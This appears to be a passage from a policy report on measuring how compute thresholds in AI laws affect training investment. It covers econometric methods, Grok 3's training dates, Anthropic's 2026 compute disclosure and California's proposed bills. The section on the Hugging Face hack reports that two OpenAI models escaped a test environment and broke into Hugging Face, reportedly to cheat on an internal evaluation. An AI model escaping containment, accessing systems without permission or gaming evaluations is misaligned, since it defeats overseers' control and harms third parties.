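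The strongest evidence that a European rule changed investment comes from data protection law. NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025) summarises a study by Jia, Jin, Leccese and Wagman of 97,717 venture deals in 24 EU countries and the US between 2014 and 2019. After GDPR took effect in May 2018, the monthly number of EU deals led by US investors fell by 21% relative to US deals, and the amount invested fell by 13%. The researchers estimated the loss at about $1.6 billion a year. They found no significant fall in EU deals by European investors, and the drop in US-led investment became smaller over time.

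Start-ups that relied on data lost the most, as one would expect if GDPR was the cause. US investors also moved toward joining European deals as junior partners, and the share of European deals with investors from both sides of the Atlantic rose by 37 percentage points. Two of the four researchers acknowledge support from the Data Catalyst Institute.

Part of the 21% fall might reflect investors moving money from European to American start-ups rather than investing less. Suppose US investors led 80 European and 350 American deals a month, roughly the study's figures, and then switched ten of the European deals to American start-ups. European deals would fall by 12.5% and American deals would rise by 2.9%. The method would show a relative fall of about 15%, although the investors had funded as many start-ups as before. But American start-ups with European customers also had to comply with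 GDPR, and any funding they lost makes the European loss look smaller.

The same thing could happen with training compute. If a developer shrinks a training run and its cloud provider rents the spare chips to a smaller rival, covered spending falls and uncovered spending rises. A difference-in-differences estimate would count the transfer twice, even though total spending on training hadn't changed.

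A GDPR-style study of AI funding would also be fragile, because a few deals account for so much of the money that one funding round could determine whether a rule seems to have helped or hurt. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) notes that mega-deals made up about 73% of global AI investment by value. In one dataset, IT infrastructure received 65% of AI venture capital in Europe in 2025, but only 28% in the EU's 27 member states. Most of the 65% came from investors in a single country.

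### Building a comparison from several countries

When no single country or company is a good match, a researcher can combine several. A synthetic control is a weighted average of unaffected units, known as donors:

no-rule forecast = w₁ × donor 1 + w₂ × donor 2 + … + wₙ × donor n

effect = actual outcome − no-rule forecast

The weights can't be negative and must add up to one. The researcher chooses them so that the average matches the affected unit as closely as possible before the rule, then assumes it would have kept matching without the rule. Abadie's *Using Synthetic Controls* (2021) illustrates this with West Germany after reunification in 1990. West Germany's best match was 42% Austria, 22% the United States, 16% Japan, 11% Switzerland and 9% the Netherlands.

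No weighted average of uncovered developers can match the spending of a frontier developer that spends more than any of them. If the frontier developer spends $500 million a year and the uncovered developers spend between $20 million and $100 million, their weighted average cannot exceed $100 million. The researcher could match growth rates instead, but would again have to assume that small and large developers' spending would grow at similar rates.

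The method is more likely to work for a mid-sized developer that trains near 10^25 FLOP and sells in the EU, with developers that have no European customers as donors. Many of those donors are Chinese companies that mainly serve their home market, though Europeans can often download their models. Abadie advises against using donors that suffered large shocks of their own during the study period. The US tightened its chip controls on China on 17 October 2023, seven weeks before the EU's threshold became public. A forecast based on Chinese developers would include the effect of those controls and would probably be too low, which would hide any harm from the European rule.

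To judge whether an estimate is unusual, the researcher repeats the calculation, treating each donor in turn as the affected unit. If many donors show gaps as large as the real one, the gap could easily be due to chance. Tomić and Dragičević did this with the EU and 11 donor countries. After the 2021 proposal, AI's share of European patents was 3.8 percentage points above that of a synthetic EU built from the US, Britain, South Korea and Switzerland. The EU ranked seventh of the 12, which gives a probability of 0.58. For GDPR, the share of privacy patents was 4.6 points below the forecast, and the EU ranked third, which gives a probability of 0.25.

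Neither result is evidence of an effect, and a test with only 12 units was unlikely to provide any. Even if the EU had ranked first, the p-value would have been one in 12, or 8.3%, which is above the usual 5% cutoff. The AI estimate relies on a single year of data after the proposal, as Tomić and Dragičević acknowledge. The United States has half the weight in the synthetic EU, but American companies also sell AI in Europe, so the planned law would have applied to them too.

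Abadie warns that the method can't detect effects about the size of the outcome's normal fluctuations. A developer's spending on final runs can easily double in a year with a flagship model and drop in a year without one. The method would therefore miss a cut of a few per cent, however well the donors matched.

### What a share price measures

Share prices react within minutes, so they might seem to avoid the long waits and vague dates of spending data. MacKinlay (1997), in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*, describes a method for measuring how an event changes the value of a company. The researcher first estimates how the company's shares usually move with the market, then subtracts that from what they did around the event:

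abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here α is the share's usual return on a day when the market doesn't move, and β is how strongly the share follows the market. The estimated effect is the sum of the abnormal returns over a few days. The key assumption is that investors learned about the event in those days and nothing else important about the company.

Italy's ban on ChatGPT on 31 March 2023 came close to meeting this condition, because it was sudden and applied in one country. Mirova's *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* summarises a study by Bertomeu, Lin, Liu and Ni, who matched Italian companies with others in Europe. During the ban, Italian companies with more exposure to generative AI underperformed by about 8.7%. Compute thresholds are less sudden, because they usually emerge from months of public negotiation.

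An IMF working paper, *Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* (2026), applies the method to the April 2021 proposal for the AI Act. Companies that had both a deeper presence in the EU and faster hiring for AI jobs saw their share prices do better around the announcement. Company size, foreign exposure and lobbying didn't explain the difference. The paper interprets this as a sign that experience with European regulation helps a company cope with the new law. That is plausible, and it shows why a rule can benefit companies that have to comply with it, since their less experienced rivals may suffer more. But this proposal also had no compute threshold, and the results are weak evidence about training, because most companies that hire AI staff never train a frontier model.

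Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 looks like a better event for testing a threshold. The bill had a 10^26 line, and it vanished on a known date. But investors react only to the part of the news that they didn't expect:

price reaction = (1 − expected probability of a veto) × full effect of a veto

If investors had thought a veto of SB 1047 was 60% likely, the change in share prices after the veto would reflect only 40% of the bill's expected effect. The veto also didn't end the prospect of regulation. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) reports that Newsom objected to standards based solely on a model's size and computing resources, and that he immediately began working with experts and legislators on a replacement. He signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto.

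Even a complete surprise would have had too small an effect to detect in Alphabet's share price. Alphabet, Google's parent company, was worth about $2 trillion at the time, so an ordinary 1% move in its shares was worth $20 billion. That is about 14,000 times the highest published estimate of compliance costs at 10^26, which is $1.4 million. A threshold mattered more for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, but they had no publicly traded shares.

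Spending records from around Newsom's veto of SB 1047 would be little better as evidence. The bill had never applied to anyone, so the veto could change only what developers expected. The federal order's 10^26 threshold also stayed in place for almost four more months, so the veto didn't leave developers above it unregulated.

The effect of President Trump's revocation of that order is even harder to measure from share prices. The Republican Party promised the repeal in its July 2024 platform, so investors probably adjusted their expectations by the November election. Trump signed the revocation on 20 January 2025, when American stock markets were closed for a public holiday. By the end of the next trading day, investors had also learned about DeepSeek's R1 and the Stargate data-centre plan. Model releases in general move these shares. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*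 (2026) found that the gap in returns between companies with high and low exposure to AI use was larger around major releases.

Suppose a researcher found an event with none of these problems. The price change would still measure expected profit rather than investment. A share's price reflects the profits that investors expect, discounted for time and risk:

price = sum of [expected profit in year t ÷ (1 + r)^t]

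In the earlier model with b = 0.5, a developer at the top of the trimming band is indifferent between trimming a run and paying compliance costs equal to 1% of the run's cost. Either choice lowers its profit by that 1%, so its share price should fall by the same amount whichever it chooses. But trimming cuts its spending on the run by 19%, while paying leaves that spending unchanged, so researchers can't infer from the share price whether the developer cut its investment.

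Profit and investment can move in opposite directions. If a rule kept smaller rivals out, the remaining developers might earn more and feel less pressure to spend on the next model. If a rule led customers to demand better safety testing, developers might earn less on each model and spend more on training.

Share prices also depend on r, the return that investors require, which rises when they see more risk. If a company's annual profit stays constant, an increase in r from 8% to 8.1% lowers its value by 1.2%, or $25 billion for a company worth $2 trillion. *US capital market consequences of the Brussels Effect* found that exposed American companies lost value around key dates in the EU's move toward stricter sustainability reporting, mainly because investors required higher returns. Shen (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Opportunity, and Regulatory Uncertainty*, argues that uncertainty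 over AI regulation also raises the returns investors require. A company's share price might therefore fall because investors are nervous about future rules, even if its profit and spending don't change.

A better approach is to measure investment directly. Canayaz and Wang (2024), in *Crafting an AI Compass*, studied AI standards around the world and found that technical standards, such as those for machine learning methods and data exchange, raised companies' AI investment. Frameworks dealing with privacy and society lowered it. The effect on company value grew as the standards matured, so an event study covering a few days would have missed much of it. Compute thresholds could raise or lower investment, since they add duties but also clarify what regulators expect.

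### Grok 3 and the revoked order

The repeal of one federal order looks like a natural experiment, in which circumstances happen to separate those under a rule from those free of it. For 15 months, the order imposed duties on developers who trained models with more than 10^26 operations, and no known model crossed that threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Four weeks later, xAI released Grok 3, the first model that Epoch AI estimates to be above 10^26. If the largest training runs had followed the trend since GPT-4, one would have crossed the threshold months earlier. This timing is consistent with the order having held developers back until its repeal, but does not prove that it did.

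The training dates rule this out for Grok 3:

| Date | xAI | Federal 10^26 rule |
|---|---|---|
| About May 2024 | Starts building its Colossus cluster | Order in force |
| Early September 2024 | Switches on 100,000 H100s | Order in force; detailed reporting rule proposed on 11 September |
| Early January 2025 | Finishes Grok 3's initial training | Order in force |
| 20 January 2025 | Continues to refine the model | Order revoked |
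| 17 February 2025 | Releases Grok 3 | No rule |

Fortune (2024) reported that xAI's Colossus cluster came online over the Labor Day weekend, 122 days after work began. xAI built it to train Grok 3, according to PC Gamer's *Elon Musk's monster wakes up as xAI turns on 'Colossus'*, so the company had committed the money months before the election that made repeal likely. Musk said that the initial training was complete and had used ten times the compute of Grok 2 (Shilov, *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon*). That stage ended in early January, according to notes from the launch (*Some Grok 3 Launch Highlights*).

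These dates are also consistent with Epoch AI's estimate that training Grok 3 took 4.6 × 10^26 operations. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100s complete about 3.5 × 10^24 operations a day, so they could have completed about 4.2 × 10^26 between early September and early January. At that pace, the run would have passed 10^26 in early October, more than three months before the revocation. If xAI started later or ran the chips less efficiently, the run would have passed 10^26 later, but still before the initial training ended in January, unless Epoch AI's estimate is more than four times too high.

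If xAI had instead waited for the repeal and started training that day, 100,000 chips would have completed only 9.7 × 10^25 operations in the 28 days before the release, about a fifth of the estimated total. *How xAI turned a factory shell into an AI 'Colossus'* (Buntz, 2025) reports the company's figure of 200,000 chips by the time of the release, but even that many would have completed less than half the total.

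GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released on 27 February 2025, fits the same pattern. The figures for its training cluster may also put it above 10^26 FLOP. Even if training took only 90 days, the shortest time in Epoch AI's range, it must have begun before the end of November 2024.

xAI trained its model while the order applied, so the reporting duty didn't stop every developer from crossing the threshold. But the dates don't show that the order had no effect, either. Nobody knows whether xAI would otherwise have built a larger cluster or started sooner, or whether another developer gave up a run of that size, so we can't infer from one company's decision how much all developers would have spent without the order.

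A model's release date is a poor indicator of when its developer decided to invest. xAI began building Colossus about nine months before it released Grok 3, and must have decided to build it even earlier. A researcher studying the effect of a rule introduced or revoked in January 2025 should look at orders for chips and data centres placed after that month, and at models released in late 2025 or 2026.

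### Eight developers

Even with a suitable comparison group and the right dates, a researcher would have very few developers to compare. According to Epoch AI, in the median year since 2010, only three models used more than a tenth of the compute of that year's largest run. The usual formulas for statistical uncertainty can fail badly with groups that small.

Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich (2025), in *Inference with few treated units*, show how badly in a simulation. They compared 100 untreated units with between one and five treated ones and made sure that the treatment had no effect. A test that should give a false alarm 5% of the time did so much more often:

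| Treated units | False alarms |
|---|---|
| 1 | 84% |
| 2 | 35% |
| 3 | 22% |
| 4 | 16% |
| 5 | 15% |

With one treated unit, there is no other treated unit to compare it with, so the formula sets the treated group's random variation to zero. Two or three treated units provide only slightly more information. Difference-in-differences has the same problem when researchers cluster standard errors by company, as they commonly do. Adding more uncovered developers doesn't help, because the problem is the small number of covered ones.

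Randomisation inference avoids that formula. The researcher counts how often a gap as large as the real one appears when the "covered" label is given to a different set of developers. In an invented example, spending over a year grew 2.8- and 3.0-fold at two covered developers, and 2.6-, 3.2-, 3.5-, 3.9-, 4.4- and 5.1-fold at six uncovered ones. The averages are 2.9 and 3.8, which looks like a large effect. The usual test gives about a 1% probability of such a gap arising by chance, mainly because the two covered developers happen to have similar growth rates.

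There are 28 ways to choose two developers out of eight, and seven of them produce a gap at least as large as the real one in either direction. A random choice would therefore produce such a gap 25% of the time, so the result is less convincing than it looked.

This calculation is valid only if any two of the eight developers could have been the covered ones, but compute thresholds cover the largest. A researcher could swap labels only among developers of similar size. If only two uncovered developers were comparable to the two covered ones, there would be six possible pairs. Swapping the covered and uncovered pairs would always give an equally large gap in the opposite direction, so the lowest probability the test could give is two in six, or one in three. Other methods that Alvarez and colleagues review use a developer's own past variation in spending, which requires a long record from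 before the rule.

The researcher can replace the assumptions of no early reaction and parallel trends with ranges. *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* (2026) adds up how much developers might have reacted in each period before the rule and combines this total with how far the trends might have diverged. Suppose difference-in-differences shows that the EU's threshold reduced covered spending by 2%. If developers might also have cut spending by up to one percentage point in each of the seven quarters before the duties applied, the true reduction is between 2% and 9%. If the two groups' trends might also have differed by up to five points in either direction, the range widens to between a 14% cut and a 3% increase.

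## Models trained below 10^26 in 2026

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released this year used less than 10^26 operations in training, and some used far less (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). Outsiders had mostly guessed wrong. California's duties, which start at 10^26, have applied since 1 January. So far, a leading developer whose models mostly fall below a new legal threshold looks more like a case of avoidance than anything else. In this section, training investment means the compute cost of one final training run.

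### What the statement covers

McCandlish gave no training compute total for any model and didn't name which models were above or below 10^26. "Most" could be a weak claim, because Anthropic releases small models alongside its flagships. Its latest group, from smallest to largest, is Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, and it would not be surprising if the first two used less than 10^26. McCandlish's statement that the models below 10^26 include "ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities" is more informative.

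The counting method is only partly known. LessWrong user backslashN (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026) reports that McCandlish later clarified that the totals include reinforcement learning. It's still unclear how Anthropic counts synthetic data, the compute of a larger model that helped to teach a smaller one, and operations in low-precision number formats, or how it treats a model that it updates several times. California's law adds the compute used for a developer's later changes to the original total, so if four releases build on one initial run, each should have a higher total than the one before.

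In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov, another LessWrong user, guesses that the models below 10^26 operations include Opus 4.5 to 4.8, while the Fable models and probably Opus 5.5 are above it. He had earlier put the initial training of the Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10^26 operations. He now guesses that they have 450 billion active parameters (those used for each token) and were trained on 60 tokens per active parameter. By the usual formula, that comes to 7.3 × 10^25 operations before reinforcement learning. These are an outsider's guesses, but the revision shows how much one sentence from a developer can change an estimate. Reinforcement learning could bring the total up to 10^26 or leave it well short.

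McCandlish's statement doesn't cover Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in 2025. Epoch AI speculatively estimates its training compute at 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, making it one of only three or four models on Epoch's list above the American threshold. But if outsiders have been overestimating Anthropic's compute, this estimate is less reliable too.

### The Hugging Face hack

McCandlish also argued that relying on the 10^26 threshold had left a serious incident outside the law. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, reportedly to find information to help them cheat on an internal evaluation. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California said the hack didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

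"Reporting threshold" could refer to the law's compute threshold or to its harm condition. The law's incident reports concern models above 10^26, so OpenAI would have had nothing to report if both models were smaller. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) explains in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that companies generally have to report unauthorised access or a loss of control when it leads to injury or damage. A break-in that caused no injury or damage might not meet that condition, whatever the models' size.

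The public record doesn't establish which condition determined the outcome. McCandlish attributes it to the compute threshold, but he also says that Anthropic can't know how much compute other developers use, so his account is weak evidence about OpenAI's models. If he is right, a second company had models trained below 10^26 that could break into another company's systems. That would support the idea that developers need less compute than they used to, but it wouldn't show why OpenAI used that amount of compute.

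The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), which announced the state's review on 18 November, recommends wider incident reporting, baseline standards for all AI companies, independent testing during training, and a power to order emergency shutdowns. It doesn't mention the 10^26 threshold, which leaves open whether California would widen reporting by relaxing the harm condition, covering smaller models, or both.

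The hack adds something to the possible benefit of training below the threshold. The earlier compliance estimates counted staff time and outside evaluators, but a developer whose agents misbehave might pay much more than that to avoid an official report.

### What each explanation predicts

Avoiding the legal threshold is one of five explanations for a capable model that used less than 10^26 operations. All five can be partly true at once, and each produces different evidence.

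| Explanation | Prediction for training compute | Other traces |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding the law | Totals gather just below 10^26 | Plans shrink after the line becomes law; the effect is strongest for a developer with no model above it |
| Better algorithms and data | Totals fall anywhere, for a given capability | Models predict text better after the same initial training compute |
| Shift to reinforcement learning | Initial runs stop growing, while later stages grow | Capability rises with little change in how well the initial model predicts text |
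| Cheaper serving | Smaller models, but trained on more text | The most heavily used models shrink most |
| Scarce chips | Runs shrink when chips are short and grow when new sites open | High rental prices; research and customers compete for the same chips |

### Better training, before and after the law

The best evidence on algorithms and reinforcement learning comes from Kaplan, who published Anthropic's pretraining loss figures on the same day as McCandlish's statement. Like OpenAI's published perplexity figures, pretraining loss falls as a model's predictions improve and leaves out reinforcement learning, so it can separate gains in the initial run from later gains. The Chinese technology site 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) gives the figures and scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

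| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |

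Faisal (2026) points out in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that an OpenAI loss can't be compared with an Anthropic one, because each company measures loss on its own data.

OpenAI's models gained 22 points from GPT-4o to o3 with almost no change in loss, and the three Sonnet models gained 10.5 points with no change. GPT-4.5 had a clearly better initial training run than o3 but scored 12 points lower. A shift to reinforcement learning would produce this pattern. Kaplan's summary is that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

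The figures measure loss, though, not the operations counted under California's law. Two models with the same loss may have had different amounts of reinforcement learning, all of which counts toward California's total. Kaplan's numbers therefore show that capability could rise without a larger initial run, but they don't give the total operations for any of these models.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) describes how new post-training methods could reduce the compute used in a whole training run. Until around September 2024, developers typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. With the new methods that followed, tripling post-training compute could improve a model at least as much as tripling pretraining compute. In Epoch AI's example, a model costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With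 the new methods, the same $2 million of post-training could bring a model pretrained for $20 million to the same overall performance, so the final run would cost $22 million instead of $202 million. The tenfold cut in pretraining is a rough estimate from limited data and varies with the benchmark.

OpenAI could have used the gain to make a better model while keeping GPT-5 as large as GPT-4.5. According to Epoch AI, refining a model that big would have needed more experiments, more compute to run them and more training tasks than OpenAI had time to prepare, at a time when Anthropic was ahead in coding. Epoch AI doesn't cite legal duties as a reason, and the dates make them an unlikely one. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, almost seven months after the federal rule ended and before Newsom signed SB 53. Both models were above the EU's threshold in any case.

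The pattern also predates GPT-5. Epoch AI notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its compute, a limit of about 6 × 10^25 operations. Epoch AI published this three days before California's governor signed SB 53, so that law can be ruled out as an influence on those models. The federal order can't be ruled out as a minor influence, because some of them appeared while it applied. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, had already warned in January 2025 that developers were turning from larger initial runs to reasoning, while legislators were still writing rules that assumed the opposite.

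Anthropic may have made the same change later. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), LessWrong user nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's capability scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, and that Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. He suggests that Anthropic's scores accelerated because it began large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI. SB 53 also became law in late 2025, so someone who studied Anthropic alone might connect the acceleration to the law, but OpenAI's similar change came a year before the law.

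Reinforcement learning can't fully explain the 2026 models' improvement, because their loss also fell, from 0.279 for the last of the three Sonnets to 0.250 for Fable 5 and 0.237 for Fable 5.2. The lower loss came from initial training, through more compute, better data or better algorithms. Opus 5.5 had a lower loss and a higher score than Fable 5.1, although Opus appears to be the smaller line of models. This suggests better methods, but nobody outside Anthropic can say how much of the gain came from them without knowing each model's compute. If Opus 5.5 used less than 10^26, Anthropic's efficiency gains must be very large. If it used more, as Nesov guesses, the case for such large gains is weaker.

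Kaplan credits algorithms with most of the recent growth in capability. According to 机器之心, he thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations in one training run, even if it didn't limit the speed of its own research. He is describing his own company's work, and Anthropic benefits commercially from a reputation for efficient training. But his forecast is worth taking seriously because McCandlish's statement means that Anthropic has already released frontier models without exceeding that amount.

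### Serving costs and scarce chips

Lower serving costs are a weaker explanation for training below 10^26 operations than they seem, because a smaller model needs more training text to reach the same quality. Serving takes two operations per parameter for each token, so a smaller model uses less compute to serve. For example, a hypothetical model with 200 billion parameters trains on 20 trillion tokens and then handles 100 trillion tokens for customers. Another model has half the parameters and matches its quality by training on 50 trillion tokens. The smaller model takes half as much compute to serve the same customers, but 25% more to train.

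| | 200 billion parameters | 100 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 2.4 × 10^25 | 3.0 × 10^25 |
| Serving | 4.0 × 10^25 | 2.0 × 10^25 |
| Total | 6.4 × 10^25 | 5.0 × 10^25 |

The smaller model saves 22% overall, but training it takes 25% more compute. For a given quality, serving costs therefore encourage developers to train smaller models with more compute. They would reduce training compute only if the developer accepted a less capable model, or if a larger model was used to help train the smaller one and the larger model's compute wasn't counted. Epoch AI doubts that serving costs mattered much for GPT-5, partly because OpenAI could have trained a large model and used it to help train a small one.

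A chip shortage can't have made a training run of 10^26 operations unaffordable. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI together had the equivalent of roughly three million H100s at the end of 2025, according to estimates in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. At 40% utilisation, that many chips could complete 10^26 operations in about a day. The hardware for such a run costs about $190 million at October prices, or 2% of what Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter of 2026.

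Chip scarcity still matters because chips used in a final run are unavailable for experiments or customers. If another month of experiments yields a better method, the chips are better used there. Together with better algorithms and reinforcement learning, this scarcity would lead to smaller final runs even if no law mentioned compute.

### Testing avoidance

A developer that cuts a training run to escape a legal duty has no reason to cut it further than necessary. In the earlier model of a developer's choice, with b = 0.5, trimming a planned run of 1.1 × 10^26 operations, costing about $209 million, to just under 10^26 loses about $450,000 of net value. That is worthwhile if compliance costs $1.4 million, the highest published estimate. Cutting the run to 5 × 10^25 would lose about $22 million and save nothing more in compliance. Avoidance can therefore explain a Claude model trained with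 9.5 × 10^25 operations, but it is a poor explanation for the many Claude models that McCandlish says used considerably less.

One exception to this argument is a developer that plans to keep updating a model. Since California counts the compute used for later changes, such a developer might leave room for them. If it released a first version at 6 × 10^25 and each of four updates added 10^25, only the last version would reach the threshold, and the early versions would not look like avoidance. If developers are avoiding the threshold this way, a series of updates should end, or move to a new initial run, shortly before the total reaches 10^26.

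Anthropic also gains little under the law by keeping one more model below 10^26. McCandlish's "most" suggests that at least one model this year was above the threshold. If so, the company is already covered, and keeping another model below 10^26 spares it only a transparency report and any incident reports about that model. A Claude model between 10^25 and 10^26 would also be subject to the EU's heavier duties, so much of the safety work would be necessary anyway. McCandlish expects that a threshold of 10^25 would bring more Claude models under American rules, which implies that several are in that range.

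A threshold could work more subtly, by giving engineers one more reason to look for efficient methods, as Hyperdimensional argued. But developers already have a much stronger financial reason to look for them, because halving the compute of a $190 million run saves $95 million, nearly 70 times the highest estimate of compliance costs. Anthropic would want that saving even without SB 53, and it could use the same methods in every later model.

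Anthropic's lobbying also suggests that it did not shrink its models to avoid the 10^26 threshold. Since June, it has asked for a threshold of 10^25, which would remove the benefit of staying below 10^26. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because he believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

That is less conclusive than it sounds, because companies sometimes ask for rules that hurt their rivals more. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, then asked California to strengthen it after the Hugging Face hack. OpenAI said its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Darren Kimura, a chief executive interviewed by Quiroz-Gutierrez, thinks large companies can absorb such costs but their competitors may not be able to. Anthropic, which already has a compliance staff, could have the same motive, but its request concerns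 large developers and would do little to burden a start-up. Wanting to burden rivals also would not give a company a reason to keep its own models small.

The evidence suggests that the size of these models is mainly due to more efficient training and the shift to reinforcement learning, rather than to avoidance of the threshold. It doesn't rule out that Anthropic trimmed a model or two by 10% or 15% to stay below it. Nor does it show that Anthropic is investing less. The company's total compute spending has kept rising steeply while most of its models stayed under the threshold. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need large amounts of it.

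### The missing figures

Exact training compute totals for each model would make the distance test possible. Suppose Anthropic released eight models this year trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. If the threshold had no influence and the totals were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, fewer than one model on average would fall between 8.1 × 10^25 and 10^26. The probability of four or more falling there would be about 0.4%.

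Even that result would need careful interpretation, because several Claude models may share one initial training run, which would give them similar compute totals for a reason unrelated to the threshold. Totals for each training stage would show whether they do, and whether Anthropic had moved work into activities that California might not count, such as generating synthetic data or training a larger model to teach a smaller one. OpenAI's totals for the two models in the Hugging Face hack would show whether the compute threshold alone excluded that incident from the law.

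The most useful figure is the size Anthropic planned for each run before it knew what SB 53 would require, but no regulator collects it. If Anthropic reduced a planned run from 1.2 × 10^26 operations to 9.8 × 10^25 after September 2025, and no new method explained the difference, that would be strong evidence that it was avoiding the threshold. If it had planned 5 × 10^25 all along, the threshold probably didn't affect the run's size.

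## A test that could settle the question

A change in a legal threshold offers the best chance to separate the rule's effect from the trend, because chip prices and algorithms don't shift abruptly when a threshold changes. California may soon provide such a change. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that on 7 December 2026 lawmakers introduced AB 1, which would lower SB 53's threshold from 10^26 operations to 10^25. If developers have been keeping models just below 10^26 to avoid the law, the change would remove most of their reason to do so and give developers near 10^25 a reason to stay below the new threshold. In this section, training investment means a developer's total spending on research compute, including final training runs.

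### The proposals and the dispute over them

State officials can't change SB 53's threshold themselves. An earlier draft let the attorney general adjust the definition by regulation, but lawmakers removed that power, according to the California Assembly.

IT之家 reports that Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53. In its June framework for regulating advanced AI, Anthropic (2026) instead proposed 10^25, combined with a test of the developer's size. It also wants a government agency to review these criteria at least once a year, and suggests that a capability test might eventually be needed. If a capability test replaced the compute threshold, researchers would have no cutoff at which to look for bunching.

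| Rule or proposal | Compute threshold | Size test for the heaviest duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 10^26 | Over $500 million in annual revenue | In force |
| Anthropic's framework | 10^25 | Over $500 million in annual AI revenue, or over $1 billion a year on AI R&D | Proposed in June 2026 |
| AB 1 | 10^25 | Over $100 million a year on frontier AI R&D | Introduced on 7 December 2026 |
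| SB 27 | 10^25 | Over $1 billion on frontier AI R&D in the past 12 months | Introduced on 7 December 2026 |

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that the proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOPs is too low. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) puts leading models at about 10^27, a hundred times higher, and reports his argument that large companies can absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones. But most of this year's Claude models used less than 10^26, so some frontier models are much closer to the threshold than that.

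In October, Sacks wrote that a bill drafted by Anthropic would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). If the bill keeps the June framework's size test, it would not cover start-ups until they became large. That could happen quickly, since a company that spends $100 million a year on R&D and triples its budget annually would pass $1 billion in about two years.

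His objection applies more directly to AB 1. According to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), some of the bill's duties would cover every developer above 10^25, although the strongest would begin at $100 million of annual R&D spending. Mowshowitz, who supports the bill, replies that its meaningful restrictions fall only on frontier companies and would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei*, argues more generally that licensing doesn't have to lead to regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the companies it oversees. None of them offers data on how small developers' spending responds to a threshold.

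According to the Governor of California, the state's November recommendations include a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. SB 27 would apply that idea by limiting how developers use their computing power.

### What else would change

AB 1 would be an imperfect experiment because it would change more than the threshold. It would place state-assigned evaluators inside large developers, require risk assessments before a company uses a model internally, and replace SB 53's revenue test with one based on R&D spending. If developers near 10^25 then trained smaller models, a researcher couldn't tell how much of the response came from the new threshold and how much from the tougher duties.

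Developers far above 10^26 would allow a partial check, because the old law already covers them and they would face tougher duties without a new threshold nearby. A change in their spending would roughly indicate the effect of the duties, though fixed costs matter less to companies that size. Legislators could better separate the effect of the threshold from that of the duties by lowering the threshold on one date and introducing the evaluators six months later.

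Other laws also complicate the comparison at both thresholds. The EU already has a threshold at 10^25, so models might already cluster there, and only more clustering after California's change would count as evidence. New York and Illinois would keep their thresholds at 10^26, so developers that had stayed below 10^26 would still have some reason to do so, though much of the work those states require would overlap with what California already required. The test would be cleaner if all three states moved together, preferably to 3 × 10^25, where no other law has a threshold.

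Congress could remove the state thresholds. The draft Great American AI Act would block state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). The 10^26 threshold would then lose legal force in all three states on the same day, but the act would also create a federal framework, so developers wouldn't return to having no rule. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Representative Trahan's updated FRONTIER Act would instead set a federal floor.

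### SB 27 as a source of data

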